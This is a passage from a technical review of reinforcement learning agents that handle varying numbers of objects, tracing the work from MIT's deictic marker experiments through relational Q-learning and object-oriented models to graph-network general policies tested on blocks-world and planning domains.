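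Marker agents do not have the naming problem, but their trees also grew until they reached the limit of 10,000 nodes used in the technical report. One reason is that many histories lead to the same situation. "I was looking at the green block and then looked up" describes the same state as "I was looking at the green block, looked down, looked up and looked up again". The tree cannot merge such histories, so the agent has to learn what to do after each one separately.

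The changing policy makes this worse. Finney and colleagues traced the process in a maze of seven squares, where the agent perceives only which neighbouring squares are blocked. Early in learning, the tree had tested only whether the way south was blocked, so it still grouped two squares with openings on different sides. Under its policy at that stage, the agent usually entered one of them by moving east and the other by moving south or west. Its last action therefore predicted which of the two it was in, and the tree split on that action. When the policy improves, that split is no longer useful, but the algorithm cannot remove it and must repeat every later split on both sides. A larger tree can also hold a more complicated policy, which in turn requires a larger tree to predict its rewards. Finney and colleagues call this an "arms race". When they fixed the policy and let only the tree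 grow, the unnecessary splits almost disappeared, which supports their explanation.

Finney tried growing a new tree from the policy that an earlier tree had learned. The new trees were smaller, but the agents performed no better.

### The red block that history cannot place

While trying to build a compact tree by hand, the group found a more basic problem. They had assumed in their technical report that an agent could always tell similar situations apart by looking back far enough. The conference paper disproves this with an example that needs only the red and green blocks.

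When the agent is looking at the red block with an empty hand, it should pick the block up if it is still on the green one, but look for the green block if it has already moved the red one to the table. Sometimes the agent's last step shows which situation it is in, as when it has just looked up from the green block or put a block down on the table. But if it was looking at the table and then chose "look at a red block", its last step is consistent with both situations.

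A longer window does not guarantee an answer, because some sequence of actions can fill any fixed number of remembered steps with uninformative moves. For example, the agent could alternate between looking at the table and looking at the red block until it remembered nothing else. An agent that remembered the whole episode could do better, because every episode starts with the red block on the green one and it could keep track of what it had moved since. But none of the agents in the study remembered the whole episode.

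This leaves the agent with a circular problem. Its history becomes informative when it habitually looks in useful places, for example by moving up from the green block before deciding. But to learn that habit, it must already be able to tell which situations led to reward. A propositional agent avoids this problem because its current observation always shows where the red block is.

### Why good policies did not last

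The thesis explains why marker agents found good policies and then lost them. Finney built a tree by hand that could represent a good policy, so the agent only had to learn the values. In every run, the agent still found the best policy and later lost it. The problem came from a single ambiguous situation, in which the agent's hand is empty and it is looking at the green block but does not know whether the red block is on top. It can look up to find out or immediately try to pick up the green block.

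With a reward of 2 and a discount of 0.9 per step, Finney's formulas give the following values for an agent that otherwise follows the good policy:

| Action | Red block still on top | Red block gone |
|---|---|---|
| Look up first | 1.19 | 1.70 |
| Try to pick up | 0.87 | 2.00 |

The agent cannot distinguish the two columns, so it learns an average value for each action. Under the good policy, it visits each situation once per episode, and the averages are about 1.44 for looking up and 1.43 for picking up. If the red block is on top in fewer than 48 per cent of the agent's recent visits, picking up appears better and the agent switches to it. It then repeatedly tries to lift a covered block, the value of picking up falls sharply, and it switches back. With a discount factor slightly below 0.89, the agent is certain to wrongly switch to picking up even if it visits the two situations equally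 often.

Whitehead and Ballard had found the same instability in their row of seven states, but their remedy does not work here. They could teach the agent to avoid ambiguous views because the height input made the view of the green block unambiguous. In the MIT task, the agent has to look at the green block to finish, and that view does not show what is above it. Finney also tried learning from the total reward of completed episodes instead of updating after each step. This was much more stable but slower, and the agents still lapsed occasionally.

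### No policy moved from five blocks to six

Finney and colleagues trained new agents in each world, so their study gives only indirect evidence about generalisation across numbers of objects. They compared learning only at five and six blocks. The random-walk tests used as many as a dozen added blocks, but an agent that acts at random has learned nothing, so these tests measure how hard it is to reach the goal by chance, not whether a policy transfers.

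A transfer test from five blocks to six would have been easy to run with markers. The observation format and the 12 actions are the same in both worlds, so a trained marker agent could have been placed directly in the six-block world. The propositional agent could not, for the reasons given in the previous section. The thesis lists reuse in worlds with additional objects among the original attractions of markers. It describes a teacher who leads an agent through increasingly complex worlds while the task stays the same, but lists this among the possibilities that the group did not explore.

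The outcome of the test is hard to predict. A policy that searches upwards from the green block would work just as well with a blue block beside the stack. But the marker agents seldom kept a good policy even in the world where they had trained. The five-block world also contains no blue block, so the network's input for "blue" would have been untrained, and a single stray step of the focus could have activated it. A fair test would have needed a stable policy and a distractor in a familiar colour. By 2026, Mattes and colleagues were running frozen policies on up to thirty cubes, so the experiment missing from the MIT study has become standard for other kinds of object-centric agent.

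The experiments provide good evidence that, with these actions and learning methods, a compact observation did not make learning easier and adding one irrelevant block made it harder. The evidence against markers in general is weaker, because it comes from one task, one added block and five runs in the larger world, and changing one action reversed the ranking of the agents.

### What the MIT group proposed next

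Finney and colleagues were pessimistic about both representations. They judged that the propositional list grows too large and repeats the same state for every way of naming the objects, and that markers hide too much of the state for methods that learn values directly from observations. They considered several remedies.

One alternative was to search among policies directly, without estimating the value of each situation. Hidden information does less damage to this kind of search, because the agent compares whole policies by the reward they earn. The policy could be a small machine with a few internal states that serve as memory. However, the search can settle on a policy that no small change improves, even though much better ones exist. The authors also doubted that it would work in large, open-ended environments, where the designer does not know in advance what form a good policy should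 take. Value learning had little trouble finding good policies and only failed to keep them, so Finney suggests a compromise in the thesis: an agent could use value learning to generate candidates and replace its current policy only when a new one did better as a whole.

Another proposal was to learn a model of how the world changes, including the parts the agent cannot see. The agent could then keep an estimate of the hidden state and learn which action to take from that estimate. In the red-block example, it would remember putting the red block on the table, however many times it had looked away since. This addresses the hidden-state problem more directly than a longer window does. Finding the exact best policy from such a model would almost certainly take too much computation, so the group suggested using ordinary reinforcement learning on top of the model.

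The technical report also considers larger actions, such as a complete search for the top of a stack, so that a random choice would less often interrupt a useful sequence. Intermediate rewards might shorten the long early trials, but the authors thought it would be hard to decide how much a particular focus position is worth. Finney adds that an agent might seek actions that resolve an ambiguity, such as looking up from the green block, instead of always choosing the action with the highest expected reward.

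The most drastic proposal was to replace propositional inputs with relational representations. The group planned to combine these with a learned world model and to keep deictic names for individual objects. Finney remained convinced that an agent in the real world needs a way to ignore most of its surroundings, and thought the learning algorithm would have to include deliberate actions to find out what the agent had missed.

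## Relational Q-learning and deictic object models

A relational learner of the kind the MIT group wanted already existed. Džeroski, De Raedt and Blockeel had introduced relational reinforcement learning in 1998, according to *Integrating Guidance into Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Driessens and Džeroski, 2004). It combines Q-learning with a program that learns logical descriptions from examples. Q-learning estimates the Q-value of each state-action pair, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action in that state and then acts as well as possible. The relational learner stores these estimates in a decision tree whose tests contain variables.

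### A tree with variables in its tests

In this system, a state is the set of facts that currently hold. If a red block is on a green one and a blue block is beside them, the set is clear(red), clear(blue), on(red, green), on(green, floor) and on(blue, floor). A fourth block adds a few facts without changing the format. The agent has no hand or markers. Its actions have the form move(X, Y), which puts block X on another block or the floor, Y.

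Suppose the goal is to put the green block on the blue one. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, and each extra step multiplies the value by 0.9. The tree refers to the goal as on(A, B), with A and B standing for whichever blocks the goal names, so the same tree serves for any pair. A small tree might look like this:

- Is X the same block as A, and Y the same block as B? If so, the value is 1.
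- If not, is X somewhere above A?
  - If so, the value is 0.9 if Y is the floor and 0.81 if it is not.
  - If not, the value is 0.729.

The agent has three legal moves in this scene. For "red to the floor", X is red and A is green, so the first test fails. Red is above green and Y is the floor, so the move gets 0.9. "Red onto blue" gets 0.81 because Y is a block instead. "Blue onto red" gets 0.729 because blue is not above green. The agent therefore moves red to the floor. In the next state, "green onto blue" passes the first test and gets a value of 1.

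Tests can also introduce new objects. If a test checks whether some block Z is on X, tests further down the "yes" branch can mention Z, but those down the "no" branch cannot, because no block is on X.

This example depends on the relation "above", which the designer defines as background knowledge. The state lists only which block rests directly on which. Without "above", the tree would need one test for a block directly on A, another for a block two levels up, and so on, and a tree trained on short stacks would lack the tests for tall ones. Variables therefore make a policy independent of the number of objects only if the vocabulary contains relations that are also independent of it. For the computer game Digger, in which a digging machine collects emeralds and avoids monsters, Driessens and Džeroski supplied relations such as "nearest emerald" and "line of fire".

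### Distance to the goal and the best action

Now put a yellow block on top of the red one. The tree still gives the right action but its values are wrong:

| Move | Value from the tree | True value, one block on green | True value, two blocks on green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top block to the floor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Top block onto blue | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Blue onto the top block | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 |

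A Q-value in a task like this encodes the distance to the goal. With one more block in the way, the goal is one step further away, and every true value is multiplied by 0.9. The ranking of the three moves doesn't change, so an agent that picks the move with the highest value still acts correctly.

A Q-function learned with one number of blocks won't always generalise to another. Suppose the goal is to put all the blocks into one stack, in any order. In a five-block world, moving a block onto a stack of four finishes the task, so a tree can learn that a move onto a stack of height four or more is worth 1. With ten blocks in stacks of five, four and one, the tree gives the same value to moving the single block onto the stack of five as onto the stack of four, although the first move is progress and the second wastes a step. The rule "move a block onto the highest stack" avoids this problem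 for any number of blocks.

The original relational system had a variant, P-RRL, that uses this difference. As van Otterlo describes it, the program first learns a tree of Q-values, then uses it to label each state–action pair as optimal or not, and learns a second tree that predicts the label. The second tree can leave out how many steps remain. It depends on the first tree for correct training labels, but only at small object counts, where the Q-values are easier to learn. Van Otterlo reports that the 2001 blocks-world experiments with relational reinforcement learning successfully transferred learned knowledge to more complex related tasks.

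A designer can also help the value tree handle different numbers of blocks by providing tests that use the block count. In later blocks-world experiments, the available tests included the total number of blocks and the difference between that number and a block's height. For the stacking goal, the number of blocks minus the height of the tallest stack equals the number of moves left. A tree with this test can represent the right values for any number of blocks, although it still needs a separate leaf for each number of remaining moves, and training examples for each leaf.

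### Growing the tree one example at a time

The first version of the system was slow. Van Otterlo notes that it stored every state–action pair it encountered, searched the whole collection to update a value, and built a new tree from scratch after each episode. Driessens, Ramon and Blockeel (2001), in *Speeding up Relational Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this procedure with TG, a program that grows a single tree as examples arrive. TG is a relational version of the G algorithm, which the MIT group used for its trees. Each leaf in a TG tree keeps statistics on every test that could split it.

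TG is much faster than the original but has several weaknesses. The number of candidate tests grows with the number of variables already on the path, since a new test can combine them in more ways. This makes it impractical to store enough statistics to rearrange the tree later, so a bad early split stays. New leaves also start with empty statistics, so each split throws away experience. The user has to choose how many examples a leaf needs before it can split, and van Otterlo notes that a higher number gives a smaller tree but slower learning.

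These weaknesses matter most when reward is rare. Ten blocks have about 59 million arrangements, and only one has every block on the floor. One step before that goal, the agent can choose among 73 moves, only one of which reaches it. Driessens and Džeroski found that an agent exploring at random with ten blocks never reached the goal and so learned nothing. When they gave it demonstrations of optimal behaviour, TG learned nothing useful from 100 of them. With 500 it learned something, but improved very little afterwards through its own exploration.

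An instance-based learner called RIB did far better on this goal, and even five demonstrations could be enough. RIB stores selected examples and predicts a new value as an average of their values, weighted by similarity. To compare two scenes, it matches up the blocks that the action and goal mention and gives all other blocks the same name. It then treats each stack as a string of letters and counts the edits needed to turn one into the other. This removes most of the arbitrary names without any logical tests.

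Too many demonstrations at the start can slow TG's learning. On the stacking goal, an agent that began with 100 optimal demonstrations made no progress until they ended, probably because optimal demonstrations contain few bad moves to compare with the good ones.

### From five blocks to ten

In *Combining Model-Based and Instance-Based Learning for First Order Regression*, Driessens and Džeroski (2005) trained relational agents in worlds with three to five blocks and tested them with three to ten. They compared TG and RIB with two other methods. KBR is slower and measures similarity with mathematical functions for structured data. Trendi, their own hybrid, grows a tree and keeps a copy of RIB in each leaf. Every 100 episodes, they froze the policy and ran it from 200 random starting positions. A trial counted as a success only if the agent reached the goal in the fewest possible steps.

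On the goal of putting one named block on another, Trendi did significantly better than both TG and RIB. KBR was slightly ahead of Trendi, but the difference was within what chance could produce. Giving TG five times as many episodes did not close its gap with Trendi. The computing costs were very different:

| Learner | Computing time for one experiment |
|---|---|
| TG | 31 seconds |
| Trendi | 11 minutes |
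| RIB | 83 minutes |
| KBR | 42 hours |

TG's trees were reasonably small, averaging 28 leaves. By Finney's count, the propositional tree at MIT needed 113 just to choose which block to pick up. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the expectation that trees with variables can be smaller because they don't have to name each object.

The experiment is a flawed test of count generalisation because the agents also received five demonstrations with ten blocks after every 50 episodes, or about 250 over a full run of 2,500 episodes. They had therefore trained at the largest test count, and the counts of six to nine lay between counts they had seen. The published scores also average over all the counts, so good results at three and four blocks could obscure a weak result at ten.

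Including the demonstrations made sense because a leaf of TG and a prediction by RIB are both averages of values already seen, so neither can go below the lowest of them. In a five-block world with the stacking goal, no correct Q-value is lower than 0.66. With ten blocks on the floor, stacking takes nine moves and the best first move is worth 0.43. An agent trained only on five blocks could have ranked its moves in the ten-block world correctly, through luck or a good choice of tests, but it could not have learned their values.

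### Learning what actions do

A different approach is to learn a model of how the world changes and let a planner choose actions. Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008) did this in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, using an object-oriented version of the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. In an object-oriented MDP, each object belongs to a class and has a fixed set of attributes, and the designer defines relations between classes.

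Their main example is Taxi, a grid in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The classes are taxi, passenger, destination and wall. The original 5 × 5 grid has 26 walls, but the model uses only seven yes-or-no terms: whether there is a wall directly north, south, east or west of the taxi, whether the taxi is at the passenger's location, whether it is at the destination, and whether the passenger is in the taxi. The answers form a string of seven digits.

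The learning algorithm, DOORMAX, finds out which terms matter by comparing cases in which an action had the same effect. Suppose the taxi moves one square east when the string is 1001001, meaning that there are walls to the north and west and the passenger is inside. It then moves one square east again at 1000001. The two strings differ only in the term for a western wall, so DOORMAX replaces that digit with a star:

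1001001 combined with 1000001 gives 100*001

The wall to the west is irrelevant to driving east. Further examples replace more digits with stars until only the digit for the eastern wall is left. DOORMAX also compares possible descriptions of the effect. The first move took the taxi to column 3 and the second to column 4, so DOORMAX rejects "set the column to 3" and keeps "add 1 to the column".

This procedure leads to a simple bound. Each digit can become a star only once for each effect. With n terms and at most k different effects, the model for one action, one attribute and one type of effect needs at most

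nk + k + 1

corrections. With seven terms and one effect, that is nine. The number of walls does not appear in the formula, because a new wall adds no new term. The bound counts only the cases in which the action changed something, however. In the worst case, the agent may go through exponentially many failed actions before it sees the effects it needs.

Diuk and colleagues compared DOORMAX with a method that stores the state as a fixed set of variables and is given the dependencies between them in advance. They ran each method 100 times in the original grid and in a 10 × 10 grid with a new wall layout and eight passenger locations instead of four.

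| | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 500 | 7,200 | 14.4 |
| Steps to learn, fixed variables | 1,676 | 19,866 | 11.85 |
| Steps to learn, DOORMAX | 529 | 821 | 1.55 |

DOORMAX learns once that driving into a wall has no effect, whereas the other method has to learn this separately for each square with a wall. This is strong evidence that the amount of experience needed can stay nearly constant as a world grows. However, the agents learned afresh in each grid, so the experiment does not test whether a model learned in the small grid works in the large one. Both grids also had only one passenger.

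### The same box

The terms in Taxi refer to classes of objects. "A wall is directly east of a box" is true if at least one box has a wall directly east of it, which causes trouble when two terms need to refer to the same object. For example, in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a person pushes boxes around a walled grid, a push to the east fails if there is a wall directly east of the box the person is pushing.

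Suppose two scenes each have two boxes, one with a wall directly to its east and one in the open. The person stands directly west of the box by the wall in the first scene, and directly west of the open box in the second. Pushing east fails in the first scene and works in the second. But in both scenes, the person has a box to the east, and some box has a wall to its east. If the remaining terms also agree, the two scenes have the same string of digits, so DOORMAX has to predict the same result for both.

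This ambiguity doesn't arise with a single box, since "some box" can only mean that one. An agent could learn a correct model with one box and then make confident mistakes when a second is added. Because the format can still represent the new scene, this failure is harder to notice than that of a propositional list with no place for the extra box.

Marom and Rosman (2018), in *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by describing each change from the position of one central object. For a box, the conditions for moving east are roughly these:

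- The person is directly west of me.
- No wall is directly east of me.
- No other box is directly east of me.

"Me" refers to the same box in all three conditions, which the class-level terms could not guarantee. The model applies the same rule to each box in turn, so it needs only one rule for twenty boxes, though it must check that rule twenty times. When the rule is about the person's own movement, "me" is the person, and the rule can locate the wall relative to the box, as in "the box directly east of me has a wall directly east of it".

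Taxi with several passengers has the same difficulty. A class-level condition that the taxi is at some passenger's location does not determine which passenger gets in. Writing the condition from the passenger's perspective, as "the taxi is where I am", identifies the right passenger however many are waiting.

Unlike the MIT marker agents, Marom and Rosman's agent receives the complete state and uses the central object only to state rules. It therefore doesn't need to remember hidden information or control its attention.

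Marom and Rosman adapted DOORMAX to the deictic conditions and proved that it still learns efficiently. They also tested zero-shot transfer of the learned dynamics. According to the paper's published peer reviews (NIPS reviews, 2018), the transition rules learned in Taxi carried over to different numbers of passengers, and a model learned on one size of Sokoban grid worked on a larger one without further training. This tests the claim about dynamics because the model stayed fixed while the number of objects changed.

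One reviewer thought the method too similar to earlier relational models and to neural networks that learn interactions between pairs of objects. Another valued it as a compromise between propositional and fully relational descriptions, but judged its practical significance low. Such models need a lot of prior knowledge and do not fail gracefully when their assumptions are wrong. Here, the designer had to supply the object classes and relations, and the agent observed both without error. Marom and Rosman continued the work in *Transferable dynamics models for efficient object-oriented reinforcement learning* (2024), again aiming to use knowledge from earlier tasks to solve new ones more efficiently.

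### Rules for actions that can go wrong

DOORMAX assumes that an action always has the same result under the same conditions. Diuk and colleagues had no provably efficient algorithm for stochastic worlds, such as one where blocks can slip. Leslie Kaelbling, from the MIT group behind the 2002 experiments, worked on this problem with Hanna Pasula and Luke Zettlemoyer. Their *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (2007) implements much of what the group proposed after the marker experiments, using relational rules, a learned model of the world and deictic names for objects.

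A rule in their format has an action, some conditions and a list of possible outcomes with probabilities. The action's arguments are only the objects it acts on directly, and deictic references bring in the others. In a rule for "pick up X", for example, a reference might introduce Y as the block that X is on. If the hand is empty, the rule could give one probability to X ending up in the hand and no longer on Y, and another to X falling onto the table. Another outcome, called noise, covers everything too rare or complicated to describe, such as a whole stack collapsing. Anything not included in a normal outcome stays the same.

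Each reference has to pick out exactly one object, or the rule does not apply. This keeps learning manageable, because the program never has to search through all the ways of matching a variable to several objects. The rule can also leave out the rest of the table, so a rule that refers to X and Y is the same length for five blocks as for fifty, and the learner can fit its probabilities from examples with any mix of block counts. The tests used simple planning problems and a simulated blocks world with realistic physics. As with Marom and Rosman's models, the rules start from symbolic facts about the objects, so the results are no evidence that an agent could find the objects for itself.

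### The planner's share of the work

Even when a model transfers perfectly, the agent still has to compute a decision from it. The Taxi experiment gives some idea of how long this takes. In the larger grid, DOORMAX needed only 1.55 times as many steps, but each step took 294 milliseconds instead of 14, so total computing time for learning rose about 33-fold, from 7 seconds to 4 minutes. Diuk and colleagues do not report planning time separately, but the learned conditions have seven terms in either grid, so most of the increase probably comes from planning over 14 times as many states.

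Extra objects increase the computation needed for planning faster than extra floor space does. A passenger in the original Taxi grid can be at one of four places or in the taxi, so each additional passenger can multiply the number of states by five, although the rule for getting in does not change. In the blocks world, going from five blocks to ten raises the number of arrangements from 501 to about 59 million. Value iteration, a standard planning method, repeatedly updates a value for every state, so it soon becomes impractical as objects are added. One NIPS reviewer noted that Marom and Rosman's submitted paper did not show how well value iteration performed with the transferred Sokoban model. Accurate predictions on a larger grid are therefore evidence about the model, not about whether the agent could solve the larger puzzle in a reasonable time.

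Planners that search only part of the state space can do much better than value iteration, but as objects are added they still have to consider more moves at each step and usually find longer plans. *Fitted Q-Learning for Relational Domains* (2020) gives the size of fully written-out problems as a reason to learn values directly over variables. A relational policy avoids the search because it only has to evaluate the moves available now. But the learner has to find the conditions under which a move is good in the whole scene, which is harder than learning when a box will slide.

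## Graph networks trained on small symbolic problems

In relational Q-learning, the designer had to supply relations such as "above", but a graph network can learn to derive "above" from "on". The network keeps one vector for each object and updates the vectors in rounds by passing messages between related objects, using the same weights for every object and round. An agent trained on a handful of objects can therefore run unchanged on hundreds.

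### One round of messages

A common version of the graph network takes a list of true facts as input. Every object starts with a vector of zeros, and each relation has its own small neural network. For the fact on(x, y), the "on" network takes the vectors of x and y and produces one message for each. When an object appears in several facts, the graph network combines its messages by keeping the largest value in each position. Another small network, shared by all objects, then computes the object's new vector from its old vector and the combined message.

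For example, a red block could sit on a green one, which sits on a blue one. Each block's vector might have only two numbers, which count the blocks the network has so far found above and below it. For each pair of touching blocks, the "on" network could then send the lower block the upper block's first number plus one, and send the upper block the lower block's second number plus one.

| Block | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
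|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Green | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Blue | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |

After one round, the three vectors differ, although the network never received the blocks' names. The red block's first number is zero, so the agent can pick up that block. The blue block's vector reflects the green block after one round and the red block only after two. A stack of four blocks would need three rounds. In practice, the network learns its own rules, and its vectors usually have 32 or 64 numbers with no obvious meaning.

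### Choosing an action in parts

The output must not have a fixed size either. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2021) solves this by having the agent choose an action one part at a time. The network also has a global vector summarising the scene, which the agent uses to choose the type of action. In the blocks world the only type is move(x, y). The agent scores every block as a candidate for x, turns the scores into probabilities and samples a block from them. It then marks that block's vector, runs two more rounds of messages so that the other vectors reflect the choice, and scores every candidate for y. With thirty blocks this takes about 60 scores, whereas scoring every pair would take about 900.

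The mark on x resembles the markers in the MIT experiments, but the agent still receives the whole state.

### From five blocks to thirty

Janisch and colleagues use a blocks world with a random starting arrangement and a random goal. The graph has one node for each block and one for the ground, with one type of edge for current positions and another for goal positions. Each node's only feature is whether it is a block or the ground, so only the goal edges specify which block belongs where. The agent loses 0.1 points per move and gains 10 for reaching the goal.

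Janisch and colleagues trained eight agents on five blocks. After about 19 million steps, the agents solved every five-block problem, and with more training their solutions became nearly as short as possible. The researchers then took the best of the eight and ran it on 1,000 problems at each count from two to thirty:

| Blocks | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 30 | 54% |

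An agent trained on ten blocks from the start learned nothing. Of the methods tried, only training on a small number of blocks produced a policy for ten.

The agent had 100 moves regardless of the number of blocks. Every thirty-block problem can be solved within that limit, since putting all the blocks on the ground and then building the goal takes at most 58 moves. But the limit left much less room for wasted moves than with five blocks, where eight moves are always enough. Some of the decline may therefore come from inefficiency that was also present with fewer blocks but did not cause failures there.

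Generalisation is much easier when decisions are local, as in SysAdmin, another of their tasks. The agent looks after a network of computers and can restart any of them. Each computer is more likely to fail when the computers it depends on are down. An agent trained on 10 computers did almost as well on 160 as agents trained on 160. Whether a computer needs restarting depends mainly on its own state and that of its few neighbours, so adding computers elsewhere makes little difference. In the blocks world, by contrast, when to move a block can depend on everything beneath it.

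In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, the agent trained on 10×10 boards and then solved 89 per cent of random 15×15 boards with five boxes. The paper's abstract says that the training boards had three boxes, but its experiments section and appendix say four, so the test added only one box. The agent chose only a box and a direction, and a simple planner walked the player into position.

### General policies for planning domains

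A stricter goal is a policy that solves every problem in a planning domain, whatever the number of objects. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025, first presented in 2023), Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning can find such policies. Their network scores possible next states instead of actions. For each state, it compares every object's vector before and after the move and adds up the results. Unlike Janisch's agent, theirs therefore needs the action rules to generate the next states.

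The results for blocks were better than Janisch's. After training on problems with four to seven blocks, the agents solved all 49 test problems, which had between eight and 20 blocks. They had 30 rounds of message passing and 10,000 steps, compared with three rounds and 100 steps for Janisch's agents. The more reliable of the two training methods also produced a policy for a robot that carries balls between rooms. That policy was trained on problems with at most nine balls and solved every test problem, with up to 50 balls.

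Four of the ten domains went less well. With the same training method and a ban on revisiting states, the policies solved:

- 8 of 22 problems in Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages between cities
- 11 of 14 in Grid, where a robot uses keys to open doors
- 12 of 15 in Reward, where an agent collects items in a maze-like grid
- 15 of 22 in Spanner, where a worker collects spanners along a one-way corridor and then tightens nuts

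The other training method solved 17 of the Logistics problems, but largely by wandering. On the 15 for which the researchers had optimal plans, its plans totalled 23,839 steps, compared with 308 for the optimal ones.

### What two variables can state

The main difficulty in Logistics and Grid is that message passing cannot distinguish some situations. A graph network of this kind cannot tell two situations apart if no formula in the logic C₂ distinguishes them. C₂ allows only two variables but can count, as in "at least three blocks".

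Two variables go further than one might expect, because a formula can reuse them. This one says that x has at least two blocks above it:

∃y [ on(y, x) ∧ ∃x on(x, y) ]

The second x is a new block, and from that point the formula can no longer refer to the original one. This doesn't matter when counting the blocks in a stack, but in Logistics the agent needs to know whether a package is already in its destination city. A formula for this has to link the package to its truck, the truck to its location, and the location to its city, then check whether that city contains the package's destination. It needs a third variable to keep referring to the same package throughout.

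Suppose there are two cities, each with one truck carrying one package, and the only aeroplane is in a third city. In one scene, each package is already in its destination city. In the other, the destinations are swapped. In both scenes, every package is in a truck, every truck is in a city, and each of the two cities contains the destination of exactly one package. Each object has the same kinds of neighbours in both scenes, and so do its neighbours, so the vectors are the same after any number of rounds. However much it is trained, the network must give both scenes the same value, although the packages need only a short drive in the first and a flight in the second.

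One remedy is for the designer to add the missing fact. When Ståhlberg and colleagues added an input marking which packages were in the right city, success in Logistics rose to 91 per cent. Most of the remaining failures seem to have come from the reward. The agent was learning to minimise the number of steps, but finding the shortest plan in Logistics is NP-hard, so almost certainly no compact policy is optimal for every number of packages. When the researchers instead rewarded the agent for reaching the goal without going in circles, it solved every problem, with plans about 11 per cent longer than optimal.

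A more general remedy is to give the network vectors for pairs of objects. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024), in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, add artificial facts that link the pairs (a, b), (b, c) and (a, c), so that one message can combine information about three objects. They trained on optimal solutions instead of rewards. In Logistics, with up to five cities in training and at least 15 in testing, success rose from 50 to 100 per cent. However, fifty objects make 2,500 pairs, and in the ball-carrying domain, which did not need the extra expressive power, success fell from 100 to 61 per cent. The researchers attribute the drop to slower training.

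Whether a task exceeds the limit also depends on what the designer treats as an object. If each square of a grid is an object, two variables are enough to find a way around obstacles. If the objects are the row and column numbers, a step from (x, y) to (x, y′) involves three objects, and the plain network can only estimate distances as if there were no obstacles. On small grids described this way, the plain network solved 60 per cent of the test problems, and the network with linked pairs solved all of them. A relational description that allows any number of objects can therefore still prevent the network from finding the solution.

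### How far information travels

In the Reward domain, the logic is sufficient but the network has too few rounds. Information moves one square per round, so after 30 rounds a square's vector contains no information about a reward 31 steps away. The training grids were at most 10 squares wide, but the largest test grids were 25 wide, with opposite corners at least 48 steps apart. An agent that has collected all the nearby rewards therefore cannot tell which way to go when the remaining ones are more than 30 steps away.

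More rounds help only if the network can still learn. When Janisch and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5 and 10 rounds in Sokoban, each increase improved the results, but with 15 or 20 the agent did not learn at all. In *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025) trained networks with 100 rounds by also training them to give good answers at randomly chosen earlier rounds. After training on problems with up to 14 blocks, their agents solved all 100 test problems, which had 20 to 50 blocks, choosing one action at a time without looking ahead. In Reward, however, agents trained with the two better methods solved only 58 to 85 of 100 problems, and success fell as the grids grew. Ståhlberg and Geffner suspect that information does not pass effectively between distant squares. Crossing an open grid of the largest size takes 56 steps, so 100 rounds would be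 enough, but useful information may be lost on the way.

### When the training is at fault

Some failures come from training rather than from limits on what the network can represent. In Spanner, the policies failed when there were more spanners or nuts than in training, although two variables are enough to recognise when too few spanners are left. When Ståhlberg and colleagues replaced the learned value estimates with exact ones during training, the policy solved every test. They concluded that the agent had seen too few dead ends.

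Delivery, in which a truck takes packages one at a time to the same place, shows the effect of exploration. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner started training from states drawn evenly from the whole problem, and their agents solved all 24 test problems. Ståhlberg and Geffner always started from the initial state, and their agents solved at most 12 of 100 test problems, which had larger grids. While exploring at random, these agents sometimes delivered one package but almost never several, so they typically learned to deliver only one.

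Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*. They trained networks to imitate optimal plans, then tested each policy on increasing numbers of objects until it solved fewer than 30 per cent of problems. With ordinary training on 2 to 16 blocks, the policy reached only five. The network had learned accurate values for the moves in the plans but gave much the same values to all other moves, because the plans contained no information about them. They then penalised the network whenever it failed to rate another move as worse than the planner's. With the same architecture and plans, the policy reached about 55 blocks. The true limit may be higher, since they allowed only 155 actions at that size, and unstacking and rebuilding 55 blocks can take more than 200.

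### Hundreds of blocks

The largest tests so far are in *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026), which uses problems from a 2023 planning competition. The policies were trained by reinforcement learning on problems with at most 20 blocks and tested on problems with up to 488.

The agent combines a graph network with a short search. The search tries sequences of actions from the current state and keeps only states that make some fact true for the first time. The network picks one of these states, and the agent carries out the actions that lead to it, so one decision can cover several actions. With 488 blocks there are about 238,000 possible facts of the form "this block is on that block", which would make the search too slow. The search therefore splits each fact into "this block is on some block" and "some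 block is on that block", which leaves 976, but it keeps facts in the goal whole.

The table gives the number of problems solved out of 90 in each domain. LAMA is a well-established planner that searches each problem separately, with an hour for each.

| Domain | Most objects in training | Most objects in testing | Network with search | Network alone | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 20 | 488 | 90 | 76 | 57 |
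| Spanner | 22 | 833 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Transport | 34 | 354 | 86 | 74 | 72 |
| Ferry | 25 | 1,461 | 80 | 62 | 74 |
| Rovers | 28 | 596 | 67 | 27 | 78 |
| Childsnack | 41 | 1,327 | 64 | 41 | 36 |
| Sokoban | 128 | 9,884 | 13 | 14 | 44 |
| Floortile | 40 | 1,022 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Across all ten domains, the network with search solved 668 of 900 problems and LAMA solved 586. This is strong evidence that a policy learned with twenty objects can work with hundreds, but the scores are somewhat inflated because Aichmüller and colleagues ran five versions of each policy on the test problems and reported the best. The comparison with the network alone is also uneven, because both kinds of agent were limited to 1,000 decisions. Picking up and putting down 488 blocks once each takes 976 actions, so an agent that chooses one action at a time may run out of decisions on the largest problems even if its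 policy is good.

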